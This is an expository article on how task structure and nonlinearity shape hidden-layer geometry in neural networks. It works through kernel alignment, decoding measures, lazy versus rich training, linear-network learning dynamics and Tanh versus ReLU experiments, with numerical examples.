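# How task structure and nonlinearity shape the geometry of learned representations in neural networks

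## Hidden activity as a set of points, and how its shape is measured

A neural network with a hidden layer turns each input into a pattern of activity across its hidden units. The patterns for a set of inputs form the network's representation of that set, and the distances and angles between the patterns are its representational geometry. Neuroscientists use the same term for brain recordings, where a pattern consists of the firing rates of many neurons in one experimental condition. Several of the measures below started in neuroscience.

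Two networks can give identical answers on every training example and still arrange the examples very differently in their hidden layers. This arrangement determines which other tasks a simple readout could perform from the same layer, and whether a readout trained on a few cases will generalize to the rest. It depends on the layout of the inputs, the outputs the network has to produce, and the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies to its summed input. In *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) varied the nonlinear function while holding the task fixed, and the geometry changed more than they had expected. With some functions, the hidden layer arranged examples mostly by label, while with others it kept much of the layout of the inputs. Describing these differences exactly requires a little linear algebra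 and five or six measures, which do not always agree.

### The network and its activity matrix

The simplest case has one hidden layer. For an input vector x the network computes

h = f(Wx + b),  ŷ = v·h + c

Here W holds the input weights and b the biases, f acts on each hidden unit separately, and the readout weights v and offset c turn the hidden pattern h into the output ŷ. For classification, a sigmoid function then converts ŷ into a probability. With N hidden units and P inputs, the hidden patterns form an activity matrix H with N rows and P columns. Each column is the hidden pattern for one input, which is a point in N-dimensional space. Each row lists one unit's responses to all the inputs.

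Ostojic and Fusi (2023) base their review, *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, on this table. They define geometry as the spatial arrangement of the columns, ignoring overall rotation and scale. The rows show which units respond to what. Many real neurons have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to combinations of task variables instead of a single one. Rotating the activity space changes the rows of H but preserves the distances between columns, so the same square of four points can come from two specialised units or from several hundred units with mixed responses.

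Two choices of f recur throughout the literature.

- Tanh, f(u) = tanh(u), runs from −1 to 1. Its derivative, 1 − tanh²(u), equals 1 at u = 0 and has already dropped to about 0.07 at u = 2 and at u = −2. A unit of this kind is a saturating unit: its output levels off in both directions.
- ReLU, f(u) = max(0, u), outputs zero below the threshold and grows without limit above it. Its derivative is 0 for negative u and 1 for positive u. This is a rectifying unit.

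Gradient descent multiplies each input's contribution to a unit's weight change by the derivative f′ at that input, so an input that puts the unit on a flat stretch of f has almost no influence on that unit's weights.

### Four points and their labels

Task structure means the geometry of the inputs, the geometry of the desired outputs, and how well the two match. A dichotomy is any division of the inputs into two groups, whether or not the network was trained on it. Four inputs allow three dichotomies with equal-sized groups, and eight inputs allow 35.

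Take four points x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ with the labels +, +, −, −. They could lie in the input space or in the hidden layer, since the same measures apply to both. Four arrangements are enough to show what each measure responds to:

- **XOR on a square.** x₁ = (1, 1), x₂ = (−1, −1), x₃ = (1, −1), x₄ = (−1, 1). Points with the same label sit on opposite corners. The name is short for "exclusive or": the label depends only on whether the two coordinates agree, and no straight line separates the + points from the − points.
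- **Equidistant points.** x₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), x₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. Every point is equally far from every other.
- **A square with the label along one axis.** x₁ = (1, 1), x₂ = (1, −1), x₃ = (−1, 1), x₄ = (−1, −1). The first coordinate is the label and the second is some other variable.
- **Collapse.** x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = x₄ = −1. Only the label remains.

Alleman and colleagues gave their networks input layouts ranging from the XOR square to the equidistant points. They index these layouts by a separability parameter δ, which is 0 for XOR and 1 for equidistant clusters.

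### Kernel alignment and participation ratio

To compare two geometries that live in spaces of different dimension, one compares their tables of pairwise similarities. Subtract the mean pattern from every column of H and form K = HᵀH. This is the kernel matrix, also called the representational similarity matrix, and it has one entry per pair of inputs: the inner product of their two patterns. For two such matrices the kernel alignment is

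C(K₁, K₂) = Tr(K₁K₂) / √( Tr(K₁K₁) · Tr(K₂K₂) )

where Tr, the trace, sums the diagonal. Tr(K₁K₂) amounts to multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up, and on centred data C is the ordinary correlation coefficient between their entries. It runs from 0 to 1. Write K for the kernel matrix of the hidden layer, M for that of the inputs and L for that of the desired outputs. Then C(K, M) is the input alignment, C(K, L) the target alignment, and C(M, L) says how well the inputs match the outputs before any learning.

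For a single label with values ±1, let y = (1, 1, −1, −1). Then L = yyᵀ and √Tr(LL) = 4. The numerator becomes yᵀKy, the squared length of x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄.

- XOR: the sum x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ is (0, 0), so the target alignment is 0.
- Equidistant: the sum is (1, 1, −1, −1), with squared length 4. The centred kernel matrix has 3/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 elsewhere, so Tr(KK) = 4 · 9/16 + 12 · 1/16 = 3. The alignment is 4 / (4√3) = 0.577.
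- Label square: the sum is (4, 0), with squared length 16. K has four entries of 2, four of −2 and eight of 0, so Tr(KK) = 32, and the alignment is 16 / (4√32) = 0.707.
- Collapse: K = L, and the alignment is 1.

The last three values are 1/√3, 1/√2 and 1/√1, which is no accident. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of K, that is, the amounts of variance along the principal axes of the cloud of points. The participation ratio,

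PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

counts how many dimensions the points effectively occupy. It equals 3 for the equidistant points, 2 for either square and 1 for the collapsed points. For one balanced label the target alignment then works out as the share of the variance that lies along the label, multiplied by √PR. The equidistant points devote a third of their variance to the label across three dimensions, and √3/3 = 0.577.

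The participation ratio alone cannot distinguish the XOR square from the label square because it does not use labels. Target alignment does, but it depends on variance, which is a poor guide to what a readout could recover. Stretching the label square into a rectangle with corners (±a, ±b) gives a target alignment of a² / √(a⁴ + b⁴). This is 0.994 when a = 3 and b = 1, and 0.110 when a = 1 and b = 3. Without noise, a linear readout recovers both the label and the second variable perfectly in either case. A layer can therefore have a target alignment near 1 while still encoding other variables, or a low one while the label remains easy to read.

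Input alignment also needs a baseline. When the inputs are equidistant, a hidden layer that copies their layout has an input alignment of 1. A layer that collapses completely onto the labels still has an input alignment of 0.577, because that is the alignment between the inputs and the labels themselves. In this task, a value of 0.577 therefore means that the layer has kept nothing of the input layout beyond the label.

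Rotating either set of points or scaling it uniformly does not change C, but a general invertible linear map, such as a stretch along one axis, does. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), who brought centred kernel alignment into common use for neural networks with *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that a similarity measure should change under such maps. They prove that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and the patterns are linearly independent, an invertible map can turn any arrangement into any other, so a measure that ignores such maps returns the same value for all of them. They also trained ten convolutional networks of identical design from different random starts and, for each layer of one network, looked for the most similar layer of another. Linear kernel alignment picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, against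 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for the variants of canonical correlation analysis, which discard some or all of the scale information.

The drawback is that large principal components dominate C. Written in the principal axes of the two representations, C is a sum of squared overlaps between axes, each weighted by the product of the two variances. A difference between two layers that is confined to low-variance directions therefore barely affects C, and the rectangle above is the smallest example of this.

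### Why centring matters

Only some studies subtract the mean pattern before computing alignment, and this choice can change the result a great deal. The original definition of kernel alignment, by Cristianini and colleagues in 2001, has no centring step. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) gives an example in which half the data lie at (−1, 0) with label −1, half lie at (1, 0) with label +1, and the kernel is the inner product plus 1. The labels match the positions exactly, yet the uncentred alignment is 0.707, while the centred alignment is 1. On real data the difference was often small. Across the kernels they tried on a credit-scoring dataset, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.944 with centring and 0.939 without. On a dataset of DNA splice sites, however, it was 0.95 with centring and −0.45 without, so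 kernels with higher uncentred alignment tended to be less accurate.

This problem affects hidden layers, especially ReLU layers, because their outputs are never negative and their mean pattern is therefore usually far from zero. If a fully collapsed layer has one unit that outputs 3 for both + inputs and 1 for both − inputs, its target alignment is 1 when centred but 16 / (20 · 4) = 0.2 when uncentred. Leaving out centring can also make the alignment too high. If the XOR square and the collapsed points each gain a unit that outputs 3 for every input, the centred alignment between them stays at 0, but the uncentred alignment is 1296 / √(1328 · 1312) = 0.98, nearly all of it due to the added units, which carry no information. An uncentred comparison of a Tanh layer with a ReLU layer would partly measure how far each layer's mean pattern is from zero. Centred values, such as those Alleman and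 colleagues report, also cannot be compared with uncentred values from other papers.

### Decoding, parallelism and generalisation across conditions

A variable is linearly decodable from a layer if a linear classifier can read it out. The classifier is usually a support vector machine, which picks the boundary with the widest margin. In the four-point example, the label is decodable in every arrangement except XOR. Applied to dichotomies the network never trained on, the same test measures how much other information has survived. A linear classifier can separate all three balanced dichotomies in the equidistant arrangement, two in either square, and one after collapse. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, average decoding accuracy over all balanced dichotomies and call the result the shattering dimensionality. Unlike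 the participation ratio, it depends more on noise than on variance, so a direction with little variance still counts if the noise along it is smaller.

Decodability means that a boundary exists, but the boundary for one set of conditions may not work in another. Bernardi and colleagues introduced two measures to assess whether it would.

The parallelism score measures how well a variable's coding directions align across settings of the other variables. For each setting, the coding direction is the vector from the point where the variable is − to the point where it is +. The score is the average cosine of the angle between pairs of these vectors. With four points there are only two such vectors, x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄.

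- XOR: (0, 2) and (0, −2), cosine −1.
- Equidistant: (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), cosine 0.
- Label square: (2, 0) and (2, 0), cosine 1.
- Collapse: 2 and 2, cosine 1.

Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained under some conditions and tested under others. Here, the classifier is trained to separate x₁ from x₃ and tested on x₂ and x₄, and then the two pairs swap roles. Without noise, a maximum-margin classifier trained on two points places its boundary halfway between them, perpendicular to the line joining them.

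For XOR the training points are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the classifier assigns + to everything with a positive second coordinate. It misclassifies both test points, labeling x₂ = (−1, −1) as − and x₄ = (−1, 1) as +. The swapped version fails in the same way, so CCGP is 0%. For equidistant points the classifier computes the first coordinate minus the third. Both test points score zero and lie on the boundary, so any noise determines their labels and CCGP is at chance, 50%. For the label square the boundary is the vertical line through the origin, which classifies both test points correctly, so CCGP is 100%. After collapse the test points coincide with the training points, so CCGP is again 100%.

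| | XOR on a square | Equidistant | Label along one axis | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alignment | 0 | 0.577 | 0.707 | 1 |
| Parallelism score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CCGP without noise | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Label decodable | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Balanced dichotomies decodable | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A CCGP well below chance means that the layer encodes the variable along a consistent axis whose sign flips between conditions. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports an example. A classifier learned to tell from human hippocampal activity whether the player of a pursuit game was on the left or the right of the screen. The same classifier then located the prey the player was chasing with an accuracy of 0.73, and the prey the player was ignoring with an accuracy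 of 0.32. Both values were far from those obtained with shuffled labels, and the paper interprets the second as an inverted decoding axis.

Published values of these two scores depend on how the scores are defined. Alleman and colleagues know which variables generated their inputs, so they pair points that differ only in the variable of interest. Bernardi and colleagues did not want to assume the right pairing for neural data, so they try all pairings and report the highest parallelism score. They also average CCGP over all ways of choosing the training conditions, which lowers it from 100% to 75% on the four-point label square. Two of the four possible training pairs are diagonals, such as (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a diagonal pair leaves both test points on the boundary, where accuracy is 50%.

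A high parallelism score also does not guarantee a high CCGP. If one side of the square slides so that the square becomes a parallelogram, with + at (1, 0) and (4, 2) and − at (−1, 0) and (2, 2), the coding directions are still exactly parallel and the score is 1. But a classifier trained on the first pair puts its boundary at zero on the horizontal axis, so both test points fall on the + side. CCGP is 50% whichever pair is used for training. Bernardi and colleagues warn about this case and a related one, in which the test points lie much closer together than the training points. The score also ignores the shape of the noise around each point, which can tilt a trained boundary so that it is no longer perpendicular to the line joining the two centres.

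### Decodable, abstract, and alone in the layer

Writers on learned representations often conflate three claims: that a layer contains a variable, that it encodes the variable abstractly, and that it has discarded other information. An abstract representation encodes a variable along nearly the same direction whatever the values of the other variables. The equidistant points contain the label without encoding it abstractly. The label square encodes it abstractly and keeps a second variable, equally abstract, at right angles to it. Only the collapsed arrangement has lost the other information. High decoding accuracy rules out only XOR among the arrangements in the table. High CCGP is consistent with both the square and the collapsed points, and distinguishing them requires trying to decode the dichotomies that were not part of the training.

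Neural recordings show the first distinction clearly. Bernardi and colleagues recorded from monkeys that switched between two unsignalled contexts, each with its own rules for the same four images. A linear decoder could read the context with an accuracy of about 0.9 both from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after an image appeared and from the anterior cingulate cortex shortly before the image appeared. However, CCGP for context was at chance in the first case and about 0.8 in the second.

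A network that the same group trained on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 illustrates the difference between abstraction and loss of information. It had two hidden layers of 100 units and had to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. In the second hidden layer, only those two of the 35 dichotomies had a CCGP significantly different from that of random geometries. A linear decoder could still recover all 35 with an accuracy close to 1 (0.96 on average). The network had made its two output variables abstract and kept the identity of the digits.

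The four-point example shows how little distortion this takes. If we lift x₁ and x₄ off the plane of the label square by a height c and lower x₂ and x₃ by the same amount, all three dichotomies are linearly separable at c = 0.5, where the flat square allowed two. The parallelism score drops to (1 − c²)/(1 + c²) = 0.6, the target alignment hardly moves (0.696 instead of 0.707), and noiseless CCGP stays at 100%. At c = 1 the four points are again equidistant, forming a regular tetrahedron, and CCGP falls to chance. Where generalisation succeeds, CCGP is therefore less sensitive to changes in geometry than the parallelism score, which varies gradually. This may be part of why Alleman and colleagues found tasks in which two networks differed widely in parallelism but hardly at all in CCGP, though they themselves suggest that CCGP poses an easier decoding problem when a task has few outputs.

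### Rich and lazy training

All these measures describe a layer at one moment. They reflect learning only to the extent that training has moved the layer from its random starting point. A network can fit its training data while its hidden features hardly change, and its hidden geometry is then mostly that of the inputs after a random nonlinear transformation. A wide layer of ReLU units with random weights already makes the XOR label linearly decodable, so decoding that label from a trained layer is no evidence that training made it decodable.

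The terms for the two cases are lazy training, which leaves the hidden features near their random start, and rich training, which changes them substantially. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the lazy case an exact meaning. Write g(w) for the network's outputs as a function of all its weights w, and w₀ for the initial weights. Near w₀ one can replace g by its linear approximation, g(w₀) + Dg(w₀)(w − w₀), where Dg is the derivative. Gradient descent on the true network and on the approximation always start out alike. Training is lazy if the two stay close until it stops. For squared error with targets y*, a sufficient condition is that

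κ = ‖g(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²g(w₀)‖ / ‖Dg(w₀)‖²

be much smaller than 1. In words, the derivative must change little over the distance that the weights have to travel in order to fit the data. Multiply the network's output by a factor α, keep the initial output bounded, and κ shrinks in proportion to 1/α. If the initial output is zero, the weights also move by an amount of order 1/α. Large output scale therefore means lazy training. So do large initial weights, because in a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by four.

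*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) found that the regime also depends on width, through the product of the output scale and the square root of the width. Small values of this product put the network in the rich regime. But according to *Position* (2025), a paper on layerwise linear models, linear networks can learn rich representations at any initial scale if the weights of successive layers are balanced. Most experiments treat the difference between the lazy and rich regimes as a matter of degree. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), for instance, tunes it with a single factor that controls the magnitude of the output.

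*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the most significant mark of the rich regime as hidden features that adapt to the data, which changes the layer's geometry during training. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), networks with small initial weights ended with low-dimensional representations and generalised to unseen inputs, while lazy networks kept high-dimensional representations whose form came from the initialisation, and did not generalise.

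Papers differ in how they test for laziness. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) calls training lazy when the hidden representations change by a vanishingly small amount. *Position* tracks the tangent kernel, a matrix whose entry for each pair of inputs is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights. It measures the kernel's distance from its initial value as 1 − ⟨K₀, Kₜ⟩ / (‖K₀‖‖Kₜ‖), which is one minus the uncentred alignment. The two tests are related because the gradient with respect to the readout weights is the hidden pattern itself, so the readout's part of the tangent kernel is the uncentred kernel matrix of the hidden layer. The rest of the tangent kernel comes from the input weights and depends on f′. The distance can be small despite a real change in geometry if the mean pattern is large and stays constant, for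 the same reason that a constant unit made XOR and collapse look alike.

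## What the task alone determines: networks without a nonlinearity

A network without a nonlinearity is a good baseline because its hidden geometry can come only from the inputs, the targets and the starting weights. With f(u) = u and no biases, the network computes ŷ = W₂W₁x, where W₁ holds the input weights and W₂ the readout weights for one or more outputs. A single matrix could compute the same function, but with two, the gradient for each matrix contains the other, so the weights follow nonlinear equations during training. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves these equations for a class of starting weights, and the solution gives the hidden geometry at every moment of training.

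### How a single mode grows

Assume that the inputs are whitened, meaning that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so that the sum of xxᵀ over all examples is the identity matrix. One-hot inputs, where each item switches on one input unit of its own, satisfy this exactly. Everything training can then use is in the input-output correlation matrix T, the sum of yxᵀ over all examples. For one-hot inputs, T is just the table of targets, with one column per item. Gradient descent in small steps on half the squared error gives

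τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(T − W₂W₁),  τ dW₂/dt = (T − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The singular value decomposition splits T into modes:

T = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links a pattern v across the inputs to a pattern u across the outputs, and its singular value s measures the strength of the link. Different modes have orthogonal patterns.

Suppose that each mode passes through a hidden direction of its own, with strength p on the way in and q on the way out. The modes then do not interact, and each one obeys

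τ dp/dt = q(s − pq),  τ dq/dt = p(s − pq).

Multiplying the first equation by p and the second by q makes the right-hand sides equal, so p² − q² never changes. If both strengths start out tiny, they stay nearly equal throughout. Setting p = q and writing a = pq for the strength with which the network has learned the mode,

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),  a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting value. This is a sigmoid curve. The strength hardly moves at first, because its growth is proportional to its size, then rises steeply and levels off at s. It reaches half its final value at t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1). Apart from the logarithm, learning time is inversely proportional to s, so the network learns strong modes first. Depth is responsible for this. In a network with a single weight matrix every mode approaches its final value at the same rate, as 1 − e^(−t/τ).

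Random starting weights do not route each mode through a separate hidden direction. In the full equations, however, learning aligns the incoming and outgoing weights of each mode and drives the weights of different modes apart until they are orthogonal. Saxe and colleagues checked the formula on 32 orthogonal inputs with 1,000 features each, generated from a five-level tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely. A Tanh network did too, although Saxe and colleagues caution that this probably depends on the problem. They also note that a hidden layer with fewer units than there are modes ends up representing only the strongest modes. Every other stationary point of the error is a saddle, which gradient descent eventually leaves.

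### The hidden kernel is the square root of the target kernel

For whole matrices the conserved quantity is W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ. Weights are balanced if this difference is zero, and small starting weights are nearly balanced because both terms are tiny. With one-hot inputs the hidden kernel matrix, before centring, is K = W₁ᵀW₁. Once the network reproduces its targets, the target kernel matrix is

L = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = K².

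The hidden kernel is therefore the matrix square root of the target kernel L. It has the same eigenvectors as L, and each of its eigenvalues is the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue of L. The same holds for any orthonormal inputs. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives this rule for the smallest weights that solve the task. Training from small random weights comes close to finding these weights.

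A mode of strength s has eigenvalue s² in the target kernel, s in the hidden kernel and 1 in the input kernel. On a logarithmic scale, the hidden geometry is therefore midway between those of the inputs and the targets. The hidden layer preserves the targets' distinctions and their order of importance, but the strong ones are less pronounced. The rule does not determine how these distinctions are distributed across individual units, because W₂ can undo any rotation of the hidden layer.

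With a single label, such as y = (1, 1, −1, −1), L = yyᵀ has one non-zero eigenvalue, so the rule makes K proportional to L. A linear network with small starting weights therefore maps four equidistant inputs to two points, one for each label value, and its target alignment is 1. If a nonlinear network retains any trace of the input layout in this task, that trace must come from its nonlinearity or its starting weights.

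The rule requires uncorrelated inputs. For a general input matrix X, balanced weights give K = Xᵀ(GᵀG)^½X, where G = W₂W₁ is the function the network has learned. The hidden geometry then depends directly on the layout of the inputs, and K is generally not the square root of L.

### Four items in a hierarchy

Take a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, each with its own input unit. All four grow. The animals move and the plants have roots. The canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The target matrix has one row per property:

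| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each item has three properties. It shares two with its pair-mate and one with each member of the other pair. L therefore has 3 on the diagonal, 2 within a pair and 1 between pairs. The eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, and the animal-plant eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1) has eigenvalue 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The other two, (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), separate pair-mates and each have eigenvalue 3 − 2 = 1. The singular values of the target matrix are the square roots of these eigenvalues: √7, √3, 1 and 1.

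Saxe and colleagues simulated learning of this matrix, up to an overall scale, with 16 hidden units and a₀ = 0.0001. For the unscaled matrix and the same a₀, according to the formula, the common mode is half learned at 1.92τ, the animal-plant mode at 2.82τ and the last two modes at 4.61τ. When the animal-plant mode is half learned, the common mode is 99% complete and the last two have reached less than 3% of their final strength.

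In the hidden layer, the first mode moves all four items away from the origin together and leaves the distances between them at almost zero. The second separates the animals from the plants. Only the last two separate canary from salmon and oak from rose. If training stopped at about 3τ, the network would appear to have collapsed onto a binary label, although nothing in the task favours collapse and a little more training would separate the items within each group. Saxe and colleagues compare this sequence to child development, in which children also tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

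At the end of training, the squared hidden distance is 2 within a pair and 1 + √3 = 2.73 between pairs, compared with 2 and 4 for the targets and 2 and 2 for the one-hot inputs. Centring removes the common mode exactly and leaves eigenvalues of √3, 1 and 1, so the square-root rule still holds here after centring. The alignment between inputs and targets is only 0.870, but the hidden layer's alignment is 0.970 with the targets and 0.964 with the inputs, so high alignment with one does not rule out high alignment with the other.

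These similarities affect how the network generalizes new facts. Suppose it learns that the canary has a new property by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to the new output. Its prediction for another item j is then hⱼ·h₁/‖h₁‖², where hⱼ and h₁ are the hidden patterns for item j and the canary. After training, this is 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the oak and the rose. When the network has learned only the common mode, the prediction is close to 1 for all of them. With the raw one-hot inputs instead of the hidden patterns, it would be 0 for every item except the canary.

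One-hot inputs have no structure, so any hierarchy in the hidden layer must come from the targets. Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020), in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, used such inputs to test how much the hidden geometry depends on gradient descent. They trained linear networks on eight items and 15 properties with a family of rules that added top-down feedback and Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Many of the rules brought the error to zero but produced different hidden geometries. Strongly positive feedback emphasised fine distinctions over broad ones, and with strong Hebbian learning the hidden layer no longer reflected the hierarchy. The square-root geometry therefore depends on gradient descent from small weights as well as on the task.

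### What the starting weights leave behind

Large starting weights can keep the hidden layer from reflecting the task's hierarchy, because training conserves the imbalance between the layers. Random weights of typical size σ start with an imbalance of order σ². This has almost no effect on the final geometry if σ² is small compared with the singular values, but dominates it if σ² is large. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same task from different random starts. With small starting weights, the two networks had different unit responses but nearly the same hidden kernel matrix. The kernel matrices also differed when the starting weights were large, even though both networks computed the same function. This is possible because a readout can compensate for any invertible change of the hidden layer.

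Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, derived exact solutions for an imbalance of a simple form, W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI. The number λ is negative if the input weights are the larger ones and positive if the readout weights are. They show that the weights of wide networks with a common random initialisation approach this form. Substituting it into the derivation above gives, for one-hot inputs,

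L = K² + λK,

so a mode of strength s ends with the hidden eigenvalue √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2. At λ = 0 this is s, whatever the overall size of the starting weights. For large negative λ it is close to |λ| for every mode, and the hidden layer keeps the layout of the inputs. For large positive λ it is close to s²/λ, which makes the hidden kernel a shrunken copy of the target kernel. The next table applies the formula to the four items, for a network with four hidden units. The last column is the network's prediction for the salmon after it has learned a new property of the canary.

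| λ | Squared distance between pairs, relative to within | Input alignment | Target alignment | Prediction for salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.01 | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 1.12 | 0.994 | 0.917 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 1.37 | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.911 | 0.996 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.97 | 0.874 | 1.000 | 0.65 |

Simulations by Dominé and colleagues match the trend in the last column. In a larger semantic task, a new feature spread along the hierarchy when λ was zero or positive, and it spread more as λ grew. It did not spread when the input weights dominated.

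A network can therefore train lazily and still develop a structured hidden layer. In a network with as many outputs as inputs, a large λ of either sign makes learning exponential, with all modes progressing as 1 − e^(−|λ|t/τ), and leaves the tangent kernel almost constant, so both cases are lazy by the usual test. But when λ is large and positive, the small input weights still align with the task, and the hidden geometry reflects it. The test does not detect this because the hidden kernel is only a tiny part of the tangent kernel in this case. Dominé and colleagues call this a semi-structured lazy regime and contrast it with training from large Gaussian weights in both layers, after which neither layer showed any task structure.

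The shape of the network also affects whether training is lazy or rich. The four-item example has more outputs than inputs, so a network with large readout weights can initially produce outputs only in a four-dimensional subspace of the seven-dimensional output space, and this subspace usually does not contain the targets. Training in such a network starts lazy and then turns rich, because the readout has to change direction before the error can reach zero.

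### Geometry can change before the loss does

With small starting weights, much of the change in hidden geometry takes place while the network still performs no better than at the start. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this silent alignment. Take a single target y = s β·x, where β is a unit vector, and write w₂ for the readout weights. As long as the output is close to zero, the error is simply the target, and for whitened inputs (with τ = 1) the equations reduce to

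dw₂/dt ≈ s W₁β,  dW₁/dt ≈ s w₂βᵀ.

The part of W₁ that reads the input along β grows exponentially at rate s, while the rest stays fixed. After a time of order 1/s, the hidden kernel points along β, however small the initial weights, and from then on it changes almost entirely in scale. The loss drops later, at a time of order (1/s)·ln(s/σ²), because the weights must first grow large enough to affect the output. For s = 1 and σ = 0.01, the kernel aligns at a time of about 1 and the loss drops at about 9.

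Atanasov and colleagues observed the same order of events in nonlinear networks. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones and tracked how closely its tangent kernel aligned with the labels. The alignment settled by about time 50, but the loss and the kernel's overall size did not start to change until about time 300. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a hidden layer has not changed.

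The separation is less clean with several outputs, because the weakest mode must finish aligning before the strongest mode starts to reduce the loss. Atanasov and colleagues express this as the condition that 1/s_min be much smaller than (1/s_max)·ln(s_max/a₀). In the four-item hierarchy with a₀ = 0.0001, the two sides are 1 and 3.8, only a moderate gap. Even when the condition holds, the distances between the items keep changing as the modes reach full strength one after another.

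Correlated inputs also delay alignment. If Σ is the correlation matrix of the inputs, the first layer initially aligns with Σβ, then turns towards β while the loss is falling, so the alignment is no longer silent. For a single target, the linear network still ends up with the same collapsed geometry. In experiments on natural images, the kernel of a ReLU network also took longer to settle the further the data were from being whitened.

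### Where the baseline fails

A linear network cannot solve XOR on the square from any starting weights, because its output is a linear function of the input and no straight line separates the two labels. In the learning equations, T = 0, so every singular value is zero and no mode can grow. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) overcomes this limit by combining linear modules with gates, and uses this approach to analyse ReLU networks.

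Raising the two + corners by a height c and lowering the two − corners by the same amount takes the points from XOR at c = 0 to a regular tetrahedron, where all inputs are equidistant, at c = 1. The correlation between inputs and label becomes (0, 0, 4c), and a mode appears along the third axis. With noiseless inputs and small balanced starting weights, the network eventually fits the labels for any c above zero and collapses the four points completely, though the time this takes grows roughly as 1/c. The linear baseline therefore has no intermediate geometries at the end of training, because it either fails to fit the labels or discards everything except the label.

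It is just as rigid at the level of single units. In the version of the four-cluster task that Alleman and colleagues analyse, the readout weights stay fixed at ±1 and only the input weights learn. One unit's input weights w change by

Δw = Σᵢ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ

where εᵢ is the output error on input i multiplied by the unit's readout weight. They assume that the errors are about equally large on all four clusters, which is reasonable given the symmetry of the task. In a linear network f′ = 1 everywhere, so every update points along x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, the direction that separates the classes. For equidistant inputs this is orthogonal to x₁ − x₂. A unit that happens to respond more to x₁ than to x₂ at the start keeps exactly that preference, however long training lasts. For the preference to grow or fade, the two inputs must contribute to the sum with different weights, and with equal errors only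 f′ can make them differ.

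## Why saturating and rectifying units learn different geometries

When f is nonlinear, a hidden unit's current response to each input sets the slope of f at that input, which affects what the unit learns next. Alleman and colleagues studied how this affects a whole layer, using a task so symmetric that the inputs themselves favour no grouping.

### The four-cluster experiment

Alleman and colleagues drew four cluster centres, x₁ to x₄, at random from a normal distribution with variance 1. In a high-dimensional input space, such centres are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length, so they are roughly equidistant. Each training example was one of the centres plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The first two clusters shared one label and the last two shared the other. Networks with one hidden layer learned these labels with cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification. To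 keep the analysis simple, they trained only the input weights and froze every readout weight at +1 or −1. They trained 20 networks in each condition.

Tanh and ReLU networks both learned the label, and a linear classifier could read it from either hidden layer with increasing accuracy during training. But the Tanh layers ended with high target alignment, parallelism score and CCGP, while the ReLU layers ended with high input alignment and kept more of the arrangement of the four clusters.

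The Tanh and ReLU networks differed most clearly on the two balanced dichotomies they were not trained on: x₁ and x₃ against x₂ and x₄, and x₁ and x₄ against x₂ and x₃. Decoding accuracy for these was high in both kinds of network, but during training it fell in the Tanh networks and rose in the ReLU networks. The rise rules out the simplest explanation of the ReLU result, that the layer stayed near its random start, because accuracy would then have stayed flat.

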